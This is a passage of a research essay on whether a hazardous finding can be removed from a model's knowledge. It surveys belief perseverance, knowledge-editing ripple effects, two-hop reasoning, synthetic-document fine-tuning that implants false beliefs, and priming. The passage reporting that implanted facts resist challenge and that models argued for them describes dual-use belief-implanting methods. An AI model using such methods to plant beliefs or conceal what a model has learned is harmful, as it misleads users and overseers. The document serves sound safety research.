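T is about nine times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Learning only that the laboratory ran the test therefore raises the probability of H from 0.05 to about 0.33. Adding the positive result raises it to 0.83, close to the 0.90 that the system held before the deletion. Even a negative result would leave it at about 0.10, twice its starting value, because the reader can guess that something prompted the test.

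While E was in the dataset, the decision to run the test added no information, because E fully accounted for it. Deleting E makes the decision informative, and how informative depends on how often the laboratory tests this mechanism with and without E. If the probability of testing is 0.6 with E and 0.3 without it, T raises the probability of H only to about 0.09.

A Scientist AI that worked as intended would probably make this inference. In the formal definition by Bengio and colleagues, the dataset records which statement somebody selected at each step and that the statement was true, and the posterior depends on both. A simpler system that does not model why people run experiments would stay at 0.34.

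An operator could delete the follow-ups too, but would first have to find them. Some will be easy to recognise because they test the same mechanism and come after E. Others may look unrelated, such as a survey of old failures that somebody commissioned after using H to decide where to look. Many follow-ups will also be useful, especially if the laboratory went on to study how to repair the defence. Restoring a state from before the first experiment would avoid the sorting but lose everything learned since.

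### Can a deleted belief grow back?

Leftover shortcuts and synthetic examples might also affect H itself. In the earlier rough calculation, linked beliefs left at 0.44 raised H again after it was deleted. Further training on the remaining data could eventually undo this, but not if that data still includes the old synthetic examples.

To see why, let $h$ be the system's probability for H and $a_i$ its probabilities for linked beliefs like A. Suppose training minimises

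$$(h - 0.05)^2 + \sum_i \Big[(a_i - 0.44)^2 + (a_i - 0.1 - 0.7h)^2\Big]$$

The first term pulls H toward the value that the real data support. Inside the brackets, one term pulls each linked belief toward the old examples, and the other penalises disagreement between that belief and H. At the minimum, H is about 0.14 with one linked belief and about 0.41 with twenty. More training only brings the system closer to these values. If the real data about H count ten times as much as everything else, H falls to 0.19 with twenty linked beliefs.

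This regrowth is an inference from the training objective, and the toy calculation holds the 0.1 and the 0.7 fixed. Real training might instead settle the conflict by changing the system's belief about the link between the defences, which would keep H low but make the system's general knowledge worse. The possibility of regrowth still affects when to check a deletion, because an operator who asks about H right after resetting it will see 0.05 whether or not it is about to rise.

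### Conclusions that outlive their grounds in people

In psychological experiments, people have often kept a conclusion after learning that the information behind it was false or invented. These experiments study retraction rather than deletion, because the participants still remember the information. The closest machine counterpart is a language model that is told to disregard something in its conversation, as in the tests by Park and colleagues. The human results show that at least one kind of learner can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, but we can't infer from them how much of H would survive in a network after someone deletes the record.

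*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes experiments in which 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates were given false scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the scores at random beforehand. The participants accepted this, but their ratings of their own ability still followed the false scores. Observers who had watched the whole procedure made the same mistake about the participants. A longer debriefing that described this tendency generally removed the participants' errors about themselves.

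Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended the result to a general claim about the world and measured how much belief in it remained after people learned the evidence was invented. In their first experiment, most of the 70 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. In one version the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and in the other the unsuccessful one did. After writing a page to explain the pattern, two thirds of these readers learned that the researchers had made it up. All the students then estimated, in percentage points, how much more often successful firefighters choose the risky option than unsuccessful ones.

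| Group | Told that risk-takers succeed | Told that risk-takers fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not debriefed | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Debriefed | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |

Ten students who had read nothing about either firefighter's success averaged 25.5. More than half of the gap remained after the debriefing, although each group had only 10 or 20 students.

Anderson and colleagues suspected that the written explanations were partly responsible. Once someone has explained why something should be true, the explanation makes it seem likely even without the original evidence. Their example is a scientist who explains why early humans might have lived in a certain region and still thinks it likely after the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence. An Explainer that keeps proposing a mechanism would be a rough counterpart, except that the Predictor still evaluates each proposal separately.

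Another line of research, which uses stories, points away from stored conclusions. In one story, told as a series of messages about a warehouse fire, an early message implies that carelessness was the cause and a later one corrects it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes how people keep reasoning from the false cause even when they remember the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert describe the older explanation as an editing problem, in which people draw conclusions before the correction arrives and can't find and change them all afterwards.

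If stored inferences fully explained the effect, an early correction should help, because it leaves less time to draw conclusions. But Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that people who read the correction immediately made as many inferences from the false information as people who read it later. Giving them a different cause for the event did reduce those inferences. When a finding persists in a machine, then, stored shortcuts may not be the reason, since a forgotten copy of the record could produce the same answers. The remedy is also harder to apply to a machine. An experimenter can give the warehouse story another cause, but if H is true, the operator has no true alternative to offer.

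The average size of the effect is uncertain. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely remove the influence of misinformation. The remaining effect was very small (a correlation of −0.05) and only just statistically significant. In *Did he or didn't he?*, only one of three experiments on retracted accusations found a lasting influence on participants' opinions of the accused person.

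A later meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin combined 75 studies of science misinformation and found that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful, with a statistically nonsignificant effect of 0.11 standard deviations. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed two quantities. One is the difference between corrected people and people who saw only the misinformation, which measures what the correction achieved. The other is the difference between corrected people and people who never saw the misinformation, which measures how much of its effect remains. The meta-analysis gave the two quantities opposite signs, so they largely cancelled out.

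Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, estimated the effect of the correction and the persistence of the misinformation separately, at 0.48 and 0.39 standard deviations, but warned against citing either average because the underlying studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended combining the two and put the effect of the correction alone at 0.39. They also saw signs of selective publication, with ineffective corrections missing from one literature and weak persistence missing from the other.

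Measuring the trace that misinformation leaves after a correction requires comparing corrected people with people who never saw the misinformation. According to Chan and Albarracin, 45% of the experiments compared corrected people only with people who were still misinformed. Such an experiment can show that a correction worked, but not how much of the misinformation's effect remained. Comparing a model after deletion only with the same model before deletion would have the same limitation.

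## Experiments on whether a new fact reaches its logical consequences

Researchers have measured how far ordinary language models fall short of an ideal Predictor, which updates every linked belief by the right amount. They add one fact to a model and then ask it about other facts that follow. Most of these experiments concern people, places and events, and many replace a true fact with an invented one. A laboratory finding is usually new and true, so less of what a model has already learned would conflict with it.

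### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of tests called RippleEdits. Its abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits, though the groups it lists add up to 4,000. Half of those are facts recently added to a public database, and the rest are invented replacements for true facts. Each edit comes with about 20 to 25 questions of six kinds. If the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, they test the following:

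- Logical rules: the brother should now have Prince as a sibling.
- The new fact followed by a known one: the professions of Prince's siblings should include the brother's.
- A known fact followed by the new one: Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of its founder should change too.
- Other names: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Other correct answers: Prince's sister Tyka should still be a sibling.
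- Unaffected facts: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that change a model's weights (ROME, MEMIT and MEND). They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand, but average scores were just 38% to 66%. Models applied the edit to other names for the same subject at least 87% of the time, but did much worse on anything that required a further step. On GPT-2, the three methods scored between 14% and 39% on questions that combined the new fact with a known one.

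In samples of 200 errors after ROME edits, the model kept the old answer in only about a fifth to a quarter of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. An edit can therefore change a linked belief without correcting it, and an operator who looks only for correct consequences of H would miss such changes.

The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The fact is then only in the prompt, so there is nothing in the weights to delete. This method beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Cohen and colleagues did not test why. A likely reason is that the model can use a sentence in the prompt while it works out the answer, whereas an edit mainly changes how the model completes one particular sentence.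 The advantage also depends on the model. In *RippleCOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on RippleEdits. The prompt method scored 82% against ROME's 69% on Vicuna-7B, but 26% against ROME's 48% on the older GPT-J.

### The two-hop curse

A two-hop question is one that takes two facts to answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They used the other 243 pairs to test the models.

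The models could state the separate facts. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose output probabilities Balesni and colleagues could inspect, the right answer was about as likely as one taken at random from another question. This failure became known as the two-hop curse.

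Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model fails because it stores the facts in the wrong order. A model processes a question through a fixed sequence of layers, so it needs to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one that holds the spouse's birthplace. They forced this order by training the earlier layers on the facts about spouses and the later layers on the facts about birthplaces, but accuracy stayed near chance. Even without this training, random storage would put about half the pairs in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50%.

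The curse has exceptions that matter for a scientific finding. Models combined two new facts without written reasoning when both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one learned in pretraining, the long initial training on general text. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. A new finding about a well-known mechanism is more like the Kevin example than the Russ and Hay example, because the model has already learned a lot about the mechanism in pretraining.

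*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves, for a simple case, that a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately cannot go straight from A to C, though it may learn to if the two steps form one training sequence. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same pattern in small models that they trained from scratch on 100,000 fictional biographies. The models recalled single facts 97% of the time but answered only 1% to 2% of two-hop questions correctly. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy to as much as 76% on new questions about those people. Accuracy on questions about everyone else stayed at 1% to 2% with all nine versions of the added text. They concluded that the models had learned associations about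 particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

Other training changes do better. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that adding examples that map each linking item to itself lets models answer two-hop questions in artificial settings. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports large gains from a training method that lets a network reuse its reasoning machinery on other forms of input. These results suggest that the curse depends on how a model learns its facts, and a study of fine-tuned facts gives more direct evidence.

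### Writing a fact in the form the model reads

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that fine-tuned models can still reason with new facts, but that fine-tuning stores those facts in the wrong form. For each word of a question, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Suppose a model has learned that someone is now a citizen of Japan, and a user asks for the head of state of the country that person belongs to. The phrase "the country that person belongs to" is called the bridge, because it refers to Japan without naming it. To answer without writing out intermediate steps, the model needs a hidden state at the bridge that represents Japan while other layers look up the head of state. Shi found that fine-tuning trains the model to output "Japan" at the end of its processing, but the hidden state at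 the bridge still represents the old country.

Shi used invented edits from a benchmark called MQuAKE and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before editing, the models already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, and after editing they recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. The main test was 213 questions that start from the new fact and end in something the model already knew. The models had to answer all of them without written reasoning.

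| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning plus practice questions (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Direct weight edit (AlphaEdit) | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Read-equivalent writing (LEGIBLE) | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Plain fine-tuning did much better, at 81% to 89%, on questions where the last step was the new fact itself. For H, this would mean that a model easily reaches the finding from related topics but has trouble deriving further consequences from it. A wrong answer can also reveal the finding. On the 213 questions, models edited with plain fine-tuning or CaKE named the new object in 25% to 56% of their wrong answers. For example, a model that had learned that a skater was a citizen of Latvia gave "Latvia" as the official language of the skater's country.

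The evidence for Shi's explanation comes from patching, which replaces a single hidden state during a calculation. Shi first patched unedited models at the bridge, inserting the hidden state for the correct country, copied from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". In early to middle layers, this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the patch recovered most of the possible gain. The scores are low because Shi did not check whether the models knew the second fact. In late layers, the patch did not help because the lookup had already begun.

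Shi then patched the edited models on the 213 questions. Inserting the new country at the bridge raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% for the existing methods, and the other two models reached 35–51%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the models could take the second step once the bridge held the right country, since the patch changes only one hidden state and a wrong country doesn't have the same effect.

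LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, trains the bridge directly. It adds two terms to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ trains the model to state the fact, and $w$ sets the weight of the added terms. $h_t(d)$ is the hidden state in layer $t$ at the end of a description $d$, such as "the country of citizenship of" this person. $e_t(o)$ is the original model's hidden state in the same layer when it reads the name of the new object $o$. Reducing the distance between these two states makes the network represent the description like the name it stands for. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ keeps the representation of the same kind of description stable for three other people, so that their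 countries don't change too. The model finishes reading the bridge at layer $t$, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. None of the training data contains a two-hop question.

Accuracy depends heavily on the form of the target. It fell to 22–23% when Shi changed only the target, pulling the bridge toward the numbers that make the model output the new name. LEGIBLE also helped outside the main test, raising Llama-3's accuracy from 17% to 49% on the benchmark of Balesni and colleagues, which links fictional people to real things. Accuracy there is 67% when the question names the real thing. A larger model did not solve the problem by itself, since plain fine-tuning scored 38% in a model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 78% for LEGIBLE.

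Shi's standard scoring is lenient, because it accepts the right answer anywhere in a short output and lets the model try two wordings. Under a stricter score that rejects answers naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE still does better than the models' original knowledge, at 45% to 53% against 30% to 37%. A new fact can therefore be more useful to a model than one learned in pretraining. When Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5 could already recall, accuracy on two-hop questions whose second step was absent from the training rose from 75% to 89%. Pretraining, too, seems to store some facts in a form that the model can state but not easily use.

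### Which existing knowledge a new fact can build on

The link between H and the second defence is a statistical expectation, unlike the link between a country and its head of state. If one defence of a certain kind fails, similar ones probably fail too. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this kind of inference. They took a relation that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary animal label. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels for some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give "crab" for Munich.

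Whether the animal labels carry over to new places depends mostly on how the model represented the continents before this training. Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe, a classifier that uses weighted sums of numbers from the hidden state, could read off a place's continent. In each of eleven models, across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy before training correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the labels carried over. How well the model could recall the original facts was a weaker predictor (0.63 to 0.74). After controls for recall, the number of answers and examples, and how common the places are in text, the correlation with the probe's accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82.

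Mehri and Schütze call facts active if new knowledge can build on them in this way, and inert if the model can only recall them. The probe also helps explain mistakes. When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, that animal often belonged to a continent the probe ranked highly for Munich. The probe's top three predictions accounted for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

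Before training on a hazardous result, an operator might use such a probe to estimate which groups of defences it would reach. If the probe can clearly read "defences built like the first" as a group in the network, H would probably spread through that group. But the evidence is correlational, and each model was trained for 20 rounds on at least four examples of every label, which is much more to generalise from than one laboratory result.

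### Facts taught through thousands of documents

Editing one sentence poorly imitates how a model normally learns. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many documents that treat a fact as true. They first write a description of a world in which the fact is true, with background and likely implications. A language model then turns this into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers train on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

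Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group of countries. Others changed a recent event, added a plausible technical error (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane) or contradicted basic science (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared the documents with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit.

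The downstream tests never mentioned the fact. A model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the documents and the prompt affected the answers, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. Some effects went several steps beyond the fact. The false law of gravity, for example, changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

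Only the facts taught through documents held up well when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, but the document-trained models usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test on six facts, letting a reasoning model think for longer did not consistently weaken its belief in the document-taught facts.

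The facts that contradicted basic science took hold least well. A model might use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem and then correctly mark it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The probability a model assigned to a false fact before training predicted fairly well how deeply the fact would take hold. This makes containment harder, because a real finding fits the rest of the evidence and should be among the easier facts to implant.

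The number and variety of documents also matter. Models usually began to favour the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a single laboratory record might have little effect on a language model. But the Scientist AI's synthetic training data could repeat H many times. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, greater variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved the downstream scores. An operator who only asks a model about H directly therefore can't tell how far H has spread.

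Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply the model believed the fact, so they did not determine whether it worked out a consequence from the fact or had read it in one of the documents, which were based on a description that included implications. They also let the model write full answers, which makes their results hard to compare with Shi's one-step tests.

### Facts that hold only while they are in the prompt

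Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a fact influence a model as widely as training on synthetic documents does, without training on each fact. They fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They wanted the model to then treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge, including facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source.

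On simple questions about new facts, the success rate was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the method came close to training on documents about the fact itself. It was weaker when users pushed back, and on practical tasks the model more often mentioned where the fact came from. But the method fell short in every test on events dated after the model's training data ended. These events are the closest match to a new laboratory finding, because the model has no earlier knowledge of them.

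H would be easy to withdraw if it were kept in a prompt, and the comparison suggests that a model could still use it quite widely while it is there. But keeping a fact in the prompt and out of the weights depends on careful training. In a preliminary test, the model accepted the false fact even without the tag at the two higher training speeds, but not at the lowest.

### Does weak spread make deletion easier?

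If a model can state H but can't combine it with anything else, removing that statement from the weights might be nearly enough. The results for plain fine-tuning give this some support. Even the 30% that Shi measured may overstate the spread, because models with the wrong country patched in still got up to 20% of the answers right. An operator who fine-tunes on a single record, never generates more data from it and removes the fact soon afterwards may have few linked beliefs to correct.

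This would be a risky basis for a general policy, though. With the same models and facts, LEGIBLE more than doubled the accuracy of plain fine-tuning, without training the models to combine facts. Slocum and colleagues got facts to affect distantly related questions just by varying the training documents. Weak spread therefore looks mostly like a fault in how fine-tuning writes facts, and developers have good reason to fix it, because a model is less useful if it can't use what it learns. The Scientist AI's training for consistency would also tend to strengthen the spread.

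Wider spread does not necessarily make deletion harder, because the model may work out a consequence when asked rather than store it separately. Shi also ran the patching test in reverse on models trained with LEGIBLE's objective, putting the old country back at the bridge. Accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%, so most of the right answers depended on that one hidden state. Removing the new fact from such a model would probably remove most of its consequences too. Documents that state the consequences outright are more of a problem, since the model could learn each one as a separate fact and keep it after losing H. Nobody has yet compared the two cases by deleting the fact, and we would learn more about H from that comparison than from another test of how well models combine facts.

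Models are much better at drawing consequences from new facts when they write out their reasoning before answering. Balesni and colleagues' models went from chance to good accuracy once they could write down the intermediate step. Weaker models may also need examples of such reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues put new facts in Vicuna-7B's prompt, it answered 21% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions correctly. Adding "Think step by step" made little difference (20%), but five worked examples raised accuracy to 87%. The examples came from the same benchmark, which probably helped.

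Written reasoning lets a model use H widely without storing its consequences in advance, so removing H completely from the weights would also stop the model from deriving them. But if the removal is incomplete, the model can use written reasoning to derive H again from the remaining linked beliefs.

The Scientist AI's slower route, through the Explainer's statements, works somewhat like written reasoning. If the system's immediate answers lag behind new facts as those of language models do, the consequences of H would appear first in the slower route's answers. A check for how far H has spread should therefore use both routes, because the system might be able to work out that the second defence fails even if its immediate answer gives that a low probability.

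## Experiments on changes with no logical link to the new fact

Training on a new fact can also change beliefs that have no logical link to it. A system might learn that the mechanism in H makes a lock fail and afterwards give the wrong founding date for the lock's manufacturer. An ideal Predictor would never do this, but a trained network can, because it keeps all its facts in the same weights. An operator who deletes H therefore also has to repair such changes and find out whether anyone could use them to work out H.

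### Why unrelated facts move together

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated how much one edit disturbs other facts in a simple case. Editing methods such as ROME treat one layer of the network as a lookup table. A list of numbers representing the subject of a question (the key, $k$) goes in, and the weights $W$ turn it into a list representing the answer (the value, $v$). If an edit makes the key $k_e$ return a new value $v_e$, the value of any other fact $j$ changes by

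$$\Delta v_j = p(k_e, k_j)\,(v_e - W k_e)$$

The bracketed term is the change the edit makes to its own fact. The factor $p$ measures how much the two keys overlap: it is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys with no overlap. When $p = 0.02$, the other fact moves one fiftieth as far as the edited one. These small shifts add up over many edits.

A network can avoid overlap only if it has room for every fact. Three neurons can represent three features separately, but six features have to overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Hu and colleagues found superposition in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most overlaps were close to zero and a few were large, and overlaps tended to be smaller in larger models. The formula covers one layer and one family of editing methods, so it applies only roughly to ordinary training.

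Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure for the network as a whole. It uses gradients. The gradient of a fact lists, for every weight, how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability of the fact's answer. Gradient similarity, or GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

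Here $q$ is a question, $a$ its answer and $\theta$ the weights. The similarity is calculated by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both gradients. In a network with only two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, so training on one fact also strengthens the other. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, so a small training step on one fact leaves the other unchanged. The calculation does not depend on whether the facts are logically related. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a closely related similarity stays fairly stable during training, so an operator might be able to estimate some side effects in advance.

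Qin and colleagues tested the measure on RippleEdits, using two editing methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. Its correlation with how well related facts updated reached 0.85. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also wrongly completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probabilities of the statement and its negation rose almost together, and their gradients were very similar. In a bilingual model, by contrast, the same fact in English and Chinese had a gradient similarity near zero, and edits in one language mostly did not carry over to the other.

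Both failures would matter for a deletion. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the defence with "fails" 8% of the time and "holds" 2% of the time. If unlearning cuts both to a tenth, both words become rare, but "fails" is still four times as likely as "holds". A deletion done in English might also leave the finding available in Chinese. The study did not test deletion, so these are inferences from how the edits behaved.

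The evidence that gradient similarity also predicts changes in *unrelated* facts is weaker. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that an edit should not change. The 0.85 correlation may also partly reflect the data falling into two clusters, successful and unsuccessful edits, since two separate clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity predicts little within each.

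Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) later examined unrelated facts directly in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*. They report that even the best editing method severely affected 16.51% of these facts. After 50 scattered edits, ROME worsened the model's predictions of unrelated facts about 200 times as much as MEMIT did.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting how much editing one fact damages another, using 1,000 pairs of an edited and an unedited fact in each of three models. Gradient similarity correlated with the damage at 0.31 to 0.69. The similarity of the two facts' hidden states in a single middle layer correlated more strongly, at 0.70 to 0.92, although a layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was closely entangled with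 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. Baser and colleagues stress that they found a correlation but did not establish a causal mechanism.

Removing a fact can also have side effects. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that models often store the same fact separately for different kinds of question, such as multiple choice and open questions, and that disabling the weights behind one can damage others. However, shared weights may sometimes make a fact easier to delete. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), the most entangled facts were the least likely to survive one unlearning method.

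### Priming

A scientific AI would more often learn from text than from edits that force one answer to change. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, a Google DeepMind study from April 2025, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues measured how training on a single short text changes a model. They wrote 1,320 texts with the help of a language model, ranging from plain facts through fantastical stories to scrambled words. Each text contains one of twelve keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. For each text, they trained a fresh copy of the model, inserting the text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. They used models from three families, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama.

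One text about hurricanes ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and they score it by how much more probable the keyword becomes after unrelated openings on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \operatorname{mean}_{T}\ \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}$$

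$T$ stands for the test openings, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If the probability of "vermilion" after that opening rises from 0.0001 before training to 0.01 afterwards, the score for that opening is 100. A word can therefore have a high score and still be unlikely.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its own text before training. Priming usually followed when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and there was very little priming above that level. The pattern held in all three model families. Dividing by small numbers doesn't explain it, because the 110 texts that share a keyword were tested with the same openings and so had the same starting probabilities.

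Three exposures to a text were enough to produce the pattern, even at one exposure every 20 batches. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, needed thousands of documents before models began to favour a false fact. A single laboratory record might therefore prime a model long before it treats the finding as true.

Priming was much weaker when the test openings concerned a different theme, such as countries instead of colours, or when the text was only in the prompt. The cause of priming is unknown. One natural explanation is that a surprising text requires larger changes to the weights. The PaLM-2 results fit this explanation, because priming rose with memorisation of the text, but this did not happen in Llama or Gemma.

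### Two ways to reduce priming

Sun and colleagues' first remedy, the stepping-stone method, rewrites the text to lead up to the surprising keyword. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a longer sentence that describes a bright red-orange before naming the colour, which makes the keyword less surprising. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, the method cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Rewording the text or adding consequences of the claim reduced priming less in PaLM-2, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. The result also supports the idea that surprise causes priming, because the method made the keyword less surprising while keeping the content.

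The other remedy cancels the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keeps the rest. Median priming fell by 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorisation stayed largely intact. In PaLM-2, prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text did not get worse. Cancelling only the largest 4% had a mild effect. Sun and colleagues found the remedy by accident and cannot explain why it works.

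Both remedies are designed to keep the finding in the model while stopping its keyword from appearing in unrelated answers. For a hazardous finding, this could protect the model's other answers, but it would also remove a visible sign that the model had learned something. Stepping-stone rewriting also adds more copies of the finding, which an operator would later have to find and delete. The second remedy undoes the largest weight changes, but the model still retains the text, so this method does not work for deletion.

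Surprising texts spread the most in this test, but that does not show that hazardous discoveries, which are often surprising, would do the same. The texts were mostly odd sentences about haggis, geysers and kumquats, and none reported a new scientific result. The threshold also applies to the probability of the next word in a sentence, while the 0.05 that the system gave H before the experiment is the probability of a hypothesis. These can differ, because a paper can report an astonishing result in predictable words, or a dull one with an unusual name in it.

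Slocum and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a related question: the facts to which models assigned the lowest probability took hold least deeply. The two findings are compatible, because a word can turn up in unrelated contexts without the model reasoning from the claim it came from. For H, the name of the mechanism might therefore spread most when the result is surprising, while the conclusion might spread most when it fits what the model already knows.

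### Damage up to five links away

The priming tests covered a few themes. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how far damage reaches across a model's knowledge. They built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and things, and checked the facts against the public database Wikidata. Two facts are one link apart if they share a person, place or thing. The researchers then taught false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, to four models with between 2 and 31 billion parameters. Each update used 150 questions about the false fact and 500 about other things to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

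Their measure is the flip rate. At each distance $d$ from the updated fact, they took up to 30 other facts and kept those that the model had answered correctly beforehand:

$$\text{flip rate}_d = \frac{\text{correct answers at distance } d \text{ that became wrong}}{\text{correct answers at distance } d \text{ before the update}}$$

Of nearly 139,000 such answers, 36% flipped. The rate was 38% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma-4-31B, so a larger model was not reliably safer. Answers flipped at all five distances. Similar names explain few of the flips, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of all pairs, although they flipped 64% of the time.

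Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts have the same answer, such as "United States". In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones, even when the update concerned a rare fact. This may be because popular facts share weights or retrieval routes with many others.

Their further claim, that updates *to* popular facts do more damage, is less secure. The effect was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisy in the other models. Yet in a smaller test on Qwen3.5-9B, with ten updates of each kind, updates to rare facts flipped an average of 85.1% of answers, compared with 80.5% for updates to popular facts. Updates to rare facts still flipped more answers when the nearest neighbours, of which rare facts have very few, were excluded. For a laboratory finding, this suggests checking well-connected general knowledge for damage first, whether or not the finding is obscure.

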